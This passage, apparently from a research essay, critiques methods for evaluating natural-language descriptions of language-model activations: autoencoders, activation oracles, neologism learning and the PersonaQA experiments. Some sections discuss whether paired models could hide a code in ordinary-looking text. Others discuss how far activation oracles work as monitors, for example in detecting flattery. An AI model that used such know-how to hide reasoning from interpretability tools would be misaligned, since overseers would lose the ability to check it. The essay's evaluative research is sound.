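3. The experimenter counts how many of them activate the feature.

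Pepper and colleagues report the hit rate, which is the percentage of passages with at least one nonzero activation of the feature, and coverage, which is the percentage of features that activate on at least one of their passages. The test uses no reference answer, so a description can outscore the official label. On a 70-billion-parameter model, descriptions from their trained adapters scored 70%, compared with 50% for the official labels.

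This test is easy to pass, though. A passage about volcanoes will also mention islands, villages and dates, so a feature that stands for islands may well activate on it, and the description "volcanoes" would count as a hit. Untrained patching, which almost never found the right Wikipedia topic, had a hit rate of 30.1% on one set of autoencoder features. The two results come from different vectors and aren't directly comparable, but the hit rate clearly doesn't mean that untrained patching described 30% of the features correctly. A better baseline would be the hit rate a feature gets from descriptions of other features.

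Varying the wording of candidate descriptions also raises the hit rate. Pepper and colleagues gave every method six candidate descriptions per feature and picked among them. With six copies of the pipeline's label, the hit rate was 36.6% on one set of features and 50.8% on another. With the original label and five paraphrases, it rose to 41.1% and 56.1%. The paraphrases contain no new information about the feature, so the gain of about five points came from having more wordings to choose from.

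In detection scoring, a scorer reads the description and a set of passages, then predicts which passages should activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the experimenter marks some tokens in a passage, and the scorer judges whether the marks fit the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) measures both by how well the scorer separates right cases from wrong ones. It attributes most of the variance in scores of this kind to choices in the pipeline.

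Pepper and colleagues point out that generation and detection can give different results. Suppose a feature responds only to volcanoes. A scorer given the label "natural disasters" will recognise most passages that activate it, but a writer given that label will often produce passages about floods and earthquakes. A writer given the label "Etna" will produce passages that activate the feature, but a scorer will miss passages about Krakatoa. Detection also depends on which non-activating passages the scorer sees. If they are about cooking and football, the scorer can separate them perfectly from the volcano passages using "natural disasters", even though that label is too broad.

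Both tests concern the inputs that activate a feature, which may differ from what the feature does to the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore also uses intervention scoring, which measures how well a description predicts the effect of changing the feature. Fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so features whose labels did poorly at fuzzing were, on average, somewhat easier to explain by their effects. A description can score well for saying when a feature activates without explaining its role in the computation.

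### Finding the topic in a list

Generation scoring suits sparse features because they are exactly zero most of the time. Every text has some projection on v_volcano, so a "hit" would need an arbitrary threshold. For their Wikipedia vectors, Pepper and colleagues used retrieval instead, the test of whether the right topic is the closest match. Closeness here comes from a separate model that turns texts into vectors and places similar texts close together, and the score is

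recall@k = (vectors whose true topic is among the k closest) / (all vectors tested).

Recall@1 requires the right topic to rank first, so a vague answer such as "a natural phenomenon" will usually fail. A larger k can reveal partial information. Untrained patching rarely ranked the right topic first, but with six attempts its recall@100 was 17.2%. Choosing 100 of the 49,637 topics at random would include the right one about 0.2% of the time, so some of the wrong descriptions must have been on roughly the right subject.

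The score also depends heavily on the list. Volcanoes are much easier to tell from chess and opera than from lava, magma chambers and Etna. Retrieval also barely tests the details of a description. "Volcanoes, especially in Iceland" will probably retrieve the volcano topic whether or not the vector has anything to do with Iceland. Details from general knowledge could even raise the score, because a language model wrote the stored labels and will have included the same associations.

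### Rebuilding the activation from the words

A more demanding approach tests whether the activation can be recovered from its description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, which take this approach. The system has two parts, both initialized from the target model. A verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of under 500 tokens. A reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z and outputs an estimate ĥ. Both are trained to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², the reconstructor by regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer samples several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

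The score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always answering with the average, and 1 is perfect recovery. The autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This needs no labels, list of topics or prior idea of what to look for, which is a big practical advantage. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that "nothing in this objective constrains" the description to be readable or to relate in meaning to the activation. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text degenerated into gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. To deal with this, they first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Claude saw only the input text and was told to imagine what a language model reading it must be "thinking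 about". The descriptions therefore start out as guesses based on the text alone, and reconstruction training has to correct any errors in them.

The two parts could also develop a code hidden in ordinary-looking sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

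Descriptions that are readable but irrelevant are harder to rule out. The verbalizer could simply quote the input, since text that recreates the context also recreates the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some quoting, though it doesn't dominate. In an informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a verbalizer first trained to quote the last 64 tokens ended with an FVE of 0.67, against 0.70 for the usual recipe, even though it got many of the details wrong. Another verbalizer, first trained on deliberately implausible summaries, reached 0.68, although a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the usual recipe. The implausible summaries still tended to quote the final word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the score. These were small runs on an older model, so the exact numbers may not generalize, but they show that a verbalizer can score highly with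 almost entirely false descriptions.

More training doesn't reliably improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, and scores on all their evaluations improved during the first 100. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing which technique the model was using on a maths problem and which historical period a book came from, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. This information may have been in the activation but contributed little to reconstructing it, so other content displaced it in the descriptions.

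### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the criterion itself is flawed. They imagine a description that makes two claims: the state responds to apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and it is where the model decides to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, the second adds nothing to the reconstruction, and one could replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector, regardless of whether the claim was true.

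Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the truth of a description's claims slightly affects reconstruction. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim related to the text also hurt more than removing an unrelated one, though both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld read this as a sign that reconstruction benefits from claims that are close to the text, since true claims are the closest on average and related false ones come next. They also note that every claim in this test was about the input text, so the result doesn't cover claims about what the model was doing with the text, which are the kind people most want to verify.

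Some researchers prefer to check a description by changing the internal state and seeing whether the output changes as the description predicts. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found a feature for Texas that became active when the model worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the Texas feature had played no role in producing the answer, the swap would probably not have had this effect.

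One can check a description from a natural language autoencoder by editing it and testing whether the model's behavior changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, then added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, though the steering worked only about half the time. In another case, they changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized", and the model gave more odd numbers. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit didn't contain the new answer.

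Still, the edit mainly tests the reconstructor. A vector built from "mouse" minus "rabbit" could push the model towards mice whether or not the original activation held a plan to write "rabbit". A closer test replaces the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description. This didn't change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it did on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. With this extra experiment, the rabbit case is decent evidence for one claim in one description.

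### Putting the description back into the prompt

Plug-in evaluation checks a description by its effect on behaviour. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) applies it to words that the researchers taught a model. The state described is an embedding, the vector that the model looks up for a token before the first layer.

The method adds a new token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and starts its embedding at that of an unrelated word such as "accurate" or "single". Each training prompt consists of an ordinary question followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", paired with one response that shows the desired behaviour and a default response that doesn't. Training makes the desired response more likely than the default one by changing only the new embedding, so everything learned about the word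 has to fit into one vector. The training set has 700 questions, with three responses to each.

Gemma never sees a definition of the new word, but it can answer questions about it. Hewitt and colleagues call these answers self-verbalizations. They collect a list of synonyms and answers to twelve open questions, such as what these responses are like, supplying the first few words of each answer. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, reads Gemma's answers along with Gemma's answers to nearly identical questions without the new word, and condenses them into one instruction.

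Plug-in evaluation then replaces the new word with the synonym or instruction and measures the behaviour on 100 other questions:

share of gap closed = (score with description − ordinary score) / (score of training responses − ordinary score).

For example, Gemma's answers ordinarily average 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training responses average 1.2. Asking for a "statement" answer lowers Gemma's average to 7.0, which closes (42.9 − 7.0) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 86% of the gap.

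| Trained behaviour | Long description | New word | Best synonym | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 127% | 103% | 24% | 13% |
| Short text | 110% | 105% | 58% | 36% |
| Flattery | 100% | 103% | 33% | 17% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Refusal | 76% | 95% | 44% | 23% |
| Long text | 39% | 36% | 24% | −1% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 32% | 103% | 5% | 2% |
| Average | 83% | 92% | 39% | 25% |

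The average of 83% may overstate how well Gemma can explain the new words. Some of its answers are quite good. For example, it said that responses to the wrong-answer word show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". But the 127% for that word, in the same row, is suspicious. Gemini's instruction for the word calls for confused enthusiasm, single random words or strings of characters, while the training responses were factually wrong answers to the question. A random string also counts as a wrong answer, so the instruction could outscore the new word while describing a different behaviour.

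The word for frequent use of "like" raised the share of "like" from 0.3% of all words to about 9%, yet the long description closed only 32% of the gap. Gemma's answers about this word were full of "like", but they described a style built from single, isolated thoughts. Gemini's instruction mentioned informal fillers such as "like", but Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini inferred this from how Gemma was writing. If so, little of even the 32% comes from Gemma's description. The same could be true of the 100% for flattery, because Gemma praised the questioner while answering the questionnaire, and Gemini could have inferred the flattery from that.

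The synonyms suggest where "isolated" came from. The embedding for the "like" word started as that of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The embedding for the short-text word started as that of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Gemma's descriptions seem to partly reflect these starting points. If so, they did draw on the internal state, but on a part of it that had little to do with the trained behaviour. Repeating the training from different starting words would test this easily.

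### "Lack" as a word for brevity

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of their new word for single-sentence answers. Gemma falsely claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its synonyms included "no", "lack", "absence" and "void". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words like "lack", which affect models in a similar way to the new word but seem unrelated to it to a human reader.

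This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice against human grading, since a human judge would have rejected "lack". It is weaker evidence that Gemma read the meaning of its new embedding. Gemini never had that embedding, so the effect of "lack" on Gemini comes from the ordinary word, whatever led Gemma to suggest it. Gemma had also suggested nine other words. In the systematic tests of the single-sentence word, "record" had no effect and "text" closed 60% of the gap. A strange request might shorten answers regardless of which word it contains, and testing randomly chosen words would show how often that happens.

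### An "evil" vector that the model described as dread

A follow-up experiment applied neologism learning to a concept vector that already had a name. The researchers built an "evil" vector for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from evil and normal replies to the same questions. When they added it to the model's activations, a judge model scored the replies 92.89 out of 100 for evil, so the name seemed accurate.

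They then trained a new word on these steered replies and asked the model to explain it. The summary of its answers was mainly about masochistic existential dread and only slightly about evil. Replies using the new word still scored 80.21 for evil. A word trained on unsteered replies to evil prompts looked like ordinary evil.

The researchers concluded that the vector may actually stand for dread, which turns into evil when nothing restrains the model. To test this, they prompted the model to be "dreadful but not evil". The replies scored only 18.71 for evil, but their activations projected about as strongly onto the "evil" vector as those of the steered replies. Results for the "sycophancy" vector were similar. The model described its word mainly as warmth, and a "warm but not sycophantic" prompt lowered the judged sycophancy score from 89.13 to 55.37.

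The prompt forbade evil, so the low score of 18.71 mostly shows that the model followed the instruction, not that the description failed the plug-in test. It doesn't show how evil the replies would have been if the prompt had mentioned only dread. The experiment does show that text can have a large projection on the "evil" vector while containing little evil, so the vector's name is at best incomplete. The case for dread in particular is weaker, because an "evil but not dreadful" prompt produced a projection only slightly smaller than the dreadful one. The researchers themselves call this mild evidence.

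One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the evil replies used to compute the vector sound like a melodramatic film villain, so the data already contained gloom. Another was not sure what it would mean for the model to have "described faithfully" its new word, and asked how odd the replies might be in all the dimensions that a projection ignores. Both points seem right. A projection is one number computed from thousands, so two replies can have the same projection but differ in almost everything else.

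The description may also be unfaithful to the vector because the model didn't receive the vector while answering. The vector changed the replies, the replies shaped the new embedding, and the model described that embedding. If strong steering makes the model's writing gloomy as a side effect, "dread" could describe the embedding faithfully but the vector poorly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that concept vectors carry unintended meanings than that the model can report them.

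### Matching the behaviour without reading the state

Plug-in evaluation tests how a description affects a model's responses when placed in the prompt, regardless of where the description came from. Anyone who sees a model give ten one-sentence answers can write "Answer in one sentence" and get an excellent score without seeing an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues could have written such descriptions without even seeing the answers, since they wrote the prompts that produced the training responses. A model can also score well by noticing its own style partway through an answer, or by guessing a common instruction that happens to work.

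Different descriptions can also produce the same behaviour. "Be concise", "you are charged by the word" and "give me a lack answer" all shorten replies, but at most one of them is likely to match how the embedding works inside the model. A high score is good evidence that a description is useful for controlling the model, but showing that the description came from the internal state would require ruling out other ways of producing it. A simple control for the 83% result would be to show Gemini only Gemma's ordinary answers to prompts containing the new word, without anything Gemma says about the word, and ask for an instruction. If Gemini's instructions again closed 83% of the gap, the score would not be evidence that Gemma can describe its own embeddings.

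## How can general knowledge pass for access to a state?

Verbalizers have the same problem as Gemma's descriptions of its new words. Someone who never saw the internal state might have given the verbalizer's answer by combining the input text with general knowledge. Li and colleagues studied this in a series of experiments that much of the later work on verbalizers responds to. They used two open models with about eight billion parameters each, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. They tested Patchscopes, which patches in one token's activation without training, and LIT, which trains a verbalizer on the activations of all tokens.

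### Asking the same questions without the activations

Earlier work had evaluated both methods on six sets of factual questions. In one, the target model reads a fragment such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". The verbalizer gets the activations and has to complete "The official currency of x". An answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens.

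Li and colleagues added a text-only baseline, in which the same model, without extra training, gets the fragment and the question as ordinary text and no activations. The table gives the accuracy for Llama, including a further test on text recovered from the activations.

| Question | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes | Text recovered from all activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
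| Country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On Ministral, the text-only baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. Neither method did better on average than reading the input, even though Patchscopes had an easier test. It patches the activation into every layer in turn and gets credit if any of the outputs contains the answer. Patchscopes' scores are also unstable. Its average on Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation one job after another instead of in parallel.

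LIT has a statistically significant lead on the two athlete questions for Llama. It may have access to something that the text-only model missed, but the lead could also come from answer length. LIT is trained to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it gets to the answer. On Ministral, LIT was behind on the athletes' sports, 0.78 to 0.83.

The tie shows that a person who already has the input text learns nothing extra from the verbalizer, at least on these questions, so these six datasets can't be used as evidence of privileged access. LIT may still have used the activations, and they may contain the answer. The text-only model computes its own activations from the same fragment, and it may well retrieve "dollar" in the same layers as the target did.

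### Recovering the text from the activations

LIT is not given the fragment, yet it performs about as well as a model that is. Li and colleagues tested whether text inversion could explain this. They trained an inverter on 8.8 million web passages to reproduce a text from the target model's activations at layer 15. Given the activations of all tokens, the inverter reproduced the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording.

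Given a single token's activation, the best inverter scored only 13. It reconstructed "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The inverter recovered the kind of sentence and the year but substituted another real stadium. Without the original, we would have no reason to doubt the reconstruction.

Li and colleagues then gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama model, which had no access to the activations, and asked it the same questions. With text recovered from all activations, the model matched LIT's average of 0.64. With text recovered from one activation, it averaged about 0.31, against 0.38 for Patchscopes. Li and colleagues write that inversion always scores higher when the verbalizers are also restricted to a single layer. This is slightly overstated, since LIT at layer 15 still scored 0.83 on athletes' sports, against 0.76 for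 the recovered text.

This experiment shows that text inversion is enough to explain LIT's average score, but it can't show that LIT works this way. A verbalizer that found "dollar" in the activations would get the same score as one that found "New Zealand" and supplied the rest from general knowledge. To distinguish them, we need questions that a verbalizer can't answer from the input text and general knowledge alone.

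### Invented people

Li and colleagues therefore invented 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the target model trained on all of these texts while the verbalizer did not. In the test, the target reads only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer has to complete "The country of origin for x" from its activations. They call this dataset PersonaQA, and it comes in three versions:

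- In the original version, the facts suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names and redistributes the facts. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing.
- PersonaQA-Fantasy makes up the names and the facts. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

| Llama's accuracy | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
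|---|---|---|---|
| Country, original | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Country, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Country, fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Board game, original | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Board game, shuffled | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Board game, fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Nearly all of LIT's success on the original version came from guessing a country that suits the name, rather than from reading the target's newly learned facts. LIT names the right country twice as often as the text-only baseline on Llama, and scores 1.00 to the baseline's 0.03 on Ministral. But when the facts are shuffled, LIT's accuracy falls to 0.03 on Llama and 0.01 on Ministral. The text-only model could have made the same guesses, but it often refused or ran past 20 tokens. A text-only baseline can therefore be misleadingly low, and beating it isn't enough to establish access to the target's state.

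Li and colleagues also scored LIT's answers about the shuffled target against the original facts, and found an accuracy of 0.94 for the country. In a case like Mohammad Aziz's, the target had learned "France", but the verbalizer, given the target's activations, answered "Pakistan". Oddly, 0.94 is higher than the 0.72 for a target that had learned the original facts. Still, the name predicts the verbalizer's answer much better than the target's training does.

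Patchscopes still scores 0.27 on board games after shuffling, but most of its apparent access is probably luck. It gets one attempt for each of Llama's 32 layers. If a single guess is right 1% of the time and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28. Li and colleagues checked the guess rate directly by giving a text-only model the same number of attempts. It scored 0.19 on both board games and sports, compared with 0.27 and 0.24 for Patchscopes.

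### Does a fact in the weights appear in the activations?

The fantasy version removes lucky guesses almost entirely, and both methods score zero on every question. The target had learned the facts, though. When Li and colleagues asked it directly to complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it was right 86% of the time for countries and between 50% and 92% for the other attributes.

A model can have a fact in its weights without representing it in its activations at a given moment. "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does little to prompt the target to retrieve his country, and if the target didn't retrieve it, even a perfect verbalizer couldn't read it from the activations. Li and colleagues have some evidence on this from a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained a linear probe on the target's activations for 160 of the people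 and tested it on the other 40. Its accuracy was between 18% and 38%, depending on the attribute, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common answers. So the activations may contain some of the facts, but not in a form that a simple probe can reliably extract.

Another of their tests suggests that the prompt matters a lot. It pairs a verbalizer trained on the original facts with a target trained on the shuffled ones. The target is given a description of someone's country and tastes that ends with "Their name is", so that it is about to produce the name. Patching activations from the target's last layers into the verbalizer recovered part of the right name in up to 14% of cases, but never the full name. Without "Their name is", the score was zero. Li and colleagues don't consider this convincing evidence of privileged access. The two models are closely related, so when a late activation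 is patched into the same layer of the verbalizer, the verbalizer mostly just finishes the target's computation. Still, it got information from the activations that it couldn't have supplied itself.

The zeros are therefore good evidence that these methods can't reveal what a model knows in general, but weaker evidence that they misread what a model is representing. The shuffled result is more damaging, because it doesn't depend on whether the target had retrieved the country. The verbalizer should have answered "France" if the activations contained it, and shouldn't have confidently answered "Pakistan" if they contained no country.

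The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people work out their own beliefs the way they work out other people's. If so, they can make the same mistakes about themselves. Šekrst and Geld describe the verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder as a machine version of this theory. LIT belongs to a different family of methods, but guessing someone's country from his name is the kind of interpretive mistake one would expect under this theory.

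### When the verbalizer knows more than the target

In all of these tests, the target has facts that the verbalizer lacks. Li and colleagues also tested the reverse by training the verbalizer on texts from the larger fantasy dataset. The target was an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on anything about the people in those texts. A faithful verbalizer should score zero here, since the target has no facts about them.

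LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Presumably the target's activations preserved the person's name, and the verbalizer used it to answer from its own training. LIT's scores on two attributes support this. When asked directly, the verbalizer's underlying model gave the correct favourite food for 93% of the people it had trained on but the correct country for only 14%, and LIT scored 0.45 on food and 0.12 on country. Some of the score must also come from guessing, because the verbalizer had learned a short list of possible answers.

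Li and colleagues also ran a test in which the target did know the facts. They gave the verbalizer the same extra training but asked about people it had not trained on. LIT averaged 0.24 across the six attributes and Patchscopes 0.35, compared with 0.27 and 0.37 when the target did not know the facts. The comparison is rough because the people differ, but it gives no sign that the target's knowledge contributed anything. Li and colleagues conclude that a verbalizer may need to share the target's knowledge to describe it. For the people it had not trained on, a simpler possibility is that the verbalizer only needed to learn which answers exist.

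| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | That a good score on these questions shows access beyond the input text | Whether the verbalizer used the activations |
| Text inversion | That LIT's average score requires more than the input text | Whether LIT recovers the text in practice |
| Shuffled facts | That a guess based on the name can earn a high score | Whether the target had retrieved the facts |
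| Fantasy facts | Nearly all lucky guesses | Whether the target had retrieved the facts |
| Verbalizer with extra knowledge | That a correct fact must have come from the target | How often this happens with ordinary models |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models are relatively small and that most of their tasks are question answering. Larger verbalizers could be better at reading activations, but they would also have more general knowledge to answer from, so it isn't clear whether scale would reduce the problem or worsen it. Factual questions may also be a particularly bad case, because a verbalizer could have memorised the answers, which it couldn't do for a question such as whether another model is about to change its answer.

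### The reply from activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* responds to PersonaQA. The original dataset wasn't public, so the researchers built a shuffled version with 100 people and 500 texts per person. They taught the facts to a copy of each target model and used an oracle trained only on activations from the model before it was taught these facts. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the fully trained oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%.

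This is evidence of some access, because the oracle couldn't have known the facts and the names no longer suggested them. Many of the answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so giving the same one of these answers every time would be right 3 to 5% of the time. But training could also have made the oracle a better guesser. A good control would be to give the oracle activations from before the model learned about these people. The names would be the same but the facts would be missing, so the oracle's accuracy would be its guess rate.

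The researchers also found that their target models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions. This suggests that the facts were only available in certain contexts, which would limit any verbalizer. A stronger reply comes from work on models trained to hint at a secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that text inversion can't explain getting three different answers about the same text from three such models.

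Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, had less success when they tried the public oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks unlike their training. The answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made things up. They attribute many of the apparent successes to text inversion. Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting the tokens near an activation, so it can easily answer by paraphrasing them. They also point out that an oracle is a capable language model and can sometimes answer from its own knowledge. An associated forum post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports some signal on tasks close to the training data but says it was very difficult to judge how well the oracles worked.

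The wording of a request for specifics can also supply the false answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the target read the fragment about the New Zealand coin, and the question to LIT included the claim that the currency must be the shekel. LIT replied that it was "indeed the Shekel". When the question included only a tentative suggestion that it was the forint, LIT answered correctly that it was the New Zealand dollar.

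### Measuring vagueness and invention with AObench

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, the benchmark they used for their improved oracles, with these complaints in mind. Its tasks include predicting what answer a model would give if its reasoning were interrupted, predicting whether the model is about to revise its approach, and noticing that a problem lacks necessary information. A judge also scores whether descriptions are specific and contain obviously made-up details.

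The test most relevant to text inversion, "Not Just Reading Tokens", gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. For example, the activations for "it was still active" could come from a story about a volcano or from one about a bank account. An oracle that only recovers those four words will give the same answer both times, so if the answer changes, the oracle must be using something else in the activations.

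This is a good test of whether the activations matter, but it can't distinguish deeper access from inversion of a longer stretch of text. The activations at "active" carry information from earlier in the passage, so an oracle that recovers the word "volcano" from them will pass.

The improved training recipe raised a combined hallucination score, where higher is better, from 68.8% to 84.6%. It also raised a score for specific answers, adjusted so that zero is chance, from 0.076 to 0.205. Both gains are useful, though specificity is still low. The hallucination score combines four tasks: avoiding obvious inventions, identifying the subject of a problem, detecting missing information and predicting numbers in a calculation. The check for inventions compares the description with the context the activations came from, so an oracle that recovered the text perfectly would do very well on it. A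 better score means fewer false claims about the text or the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show where the true claims came from.

Bauer and colleagues also found that some of the earlier results were unfairly low. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. But given a random flattering case and a random non-flattering case, the oracle assigned "Yes" a higher probability on the flattering one 83% of the time. Accuracy hid most of this signal because the oracle tended to answer "No".

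The original oracle's best result against a text-only baseline was in explaining why a model is about to backtrack in its reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the final token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. The higher score beat that of Qwen3-8B, which answered the same question after reading the full text. But Qwen3-8B had no special training, so the oracle's lead could come from its training instead of its access to the activations.

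A fairer baseline would train a second copy on the same questions and answers but give it the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They mention the result only in a footnote and say they are too uncertain to present it as strong evidence. They also note that the text-only copy is the same model, so it can compute the same activations internally. If it matched the oracle on every task, oracles would be no better for monitoring than a trained model that reads the text, but they would still be useful for checking whether a particular activation contains some information or for auditing a different model. This comparison seems like the most important missing experiment in the dispute, and it would not be very hard to run.

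### Can training stop a verbalizer from making things up?

Bauer and colleagues tried to train these faults away more directly. They used preference training, which makes the oracle more likely to give the better of two answers, but the results were unstable. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for, among other things, changing the answer when the activations came from a meaningfully different context, improved some scores and worsened others. The main obstacle was that the language model used to judge the answers couldn't reliably distinguish good ones from bad ones.

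Another option is to accept that oracles make things up and estimate when to trust them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of doing this on secret-word models. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty samples gave the best-calibrated confidence. If an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works better. Like the ten-sample filter, agreement can't detect errors that come from general knowledge, so LIT's preference for "Pakistan" in the shuffled test would probably persist across twenty samples.

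Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, take a different approach and make text inversion the method. Their system, AVPO, has an inverter that turns the activation of a text's last token into a reconstruction of the whole text, without seeing any question. A separate language model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. To improve the inverter, they sample eight reconstructions per text and use preference training with the score

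R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A.

G measures whether the reconstruction supports a correct answer about the text's main point, and D does the same for a detail. A measures how well the names and numbers in the reconstruction match those in the original. When the small model Qwen3-4B inverted Llama's activations, average accuracy on such questions rose from 0.39 to 0.62 after four rounds, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method.

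Zhao and colleagues also tested AVPO, this time with Llama as its own inverter, on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, which were unlike its training data. Earlier trained verbalizers made up a patient's name in 87 to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for AVPO. But AVPO gave the correct name only 3% of the time, so it mostly avoided false names by leaving names out. Preference training doesn't explain this large improvement, since the rate of invented names was 6% before it and 10% after. The rate probably fell because the inverter is never asked a question that demands a name. Preference training also reduced accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same as for a model that answered without any information about the patient.

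AVPO makes errors easier to find, because a user can check whether a claim appears in the reconstruction or only in the final answer. But the inverter is a language model and can fill gaps with plausible details. The evaluation also treats the source text as the correct answer, so a perfect score would mean doing as well as someone who had read the text. On PersonaQA-Shuffled, a perfect inverter would return "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the answering model would probably still say "Pakistan", but the user could see that the reconstruction doesn't mention a country.

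## How does a prompted description separate access from capability?

Larger models write better descriptions of almost anything. If a model with 72 billion parameters describes the vector v_volcano better than one with 7 billion, it may have extracted more information from the vector, or it may just know more about volcanoes. A prompted description helps to tell these apart. The experimenter gives each model the concept's name in plain text, asks for a description, and grades it the same way as the description of the vector. That grade measures how well the model can describe the concept without reading the vector. If the descriptions of the vector improve with size and the prompted descriptions don't, better access is a likely reason.

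Pepper and colleagues apply this control most thoroughly in their study of trained adapters. Much of what the adapters learn has nothing to do with the vector.

### Training an adapter while the model stays fixed

Pepper and colleagues start from the patching methods. Their prompt asks for the meaning of a placeholder and begins the answer with "The meaning of [X] is", followed by an opening quotation mark. Untrained patching puts αh in the placeholder's position before the first layer, where h is the vector and someone has to choose the scale α. Their simplest successful adapter, which they call scalar affine, inserts

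f(h) = αh + b.

Here α is a single number and b is a vector of the same length as h. For Llama-3.1-8B that makes 4,096 + 1 = 4,097 trainable numbers, compared with about eight billion in the model.

Training uses pairs of a vector and a label, such as v_volcano and "volcanoes, vents that release lava and ash". For each pair:

1. The experimenter scales h to length 1 and inserts f(h) at the placeholder.
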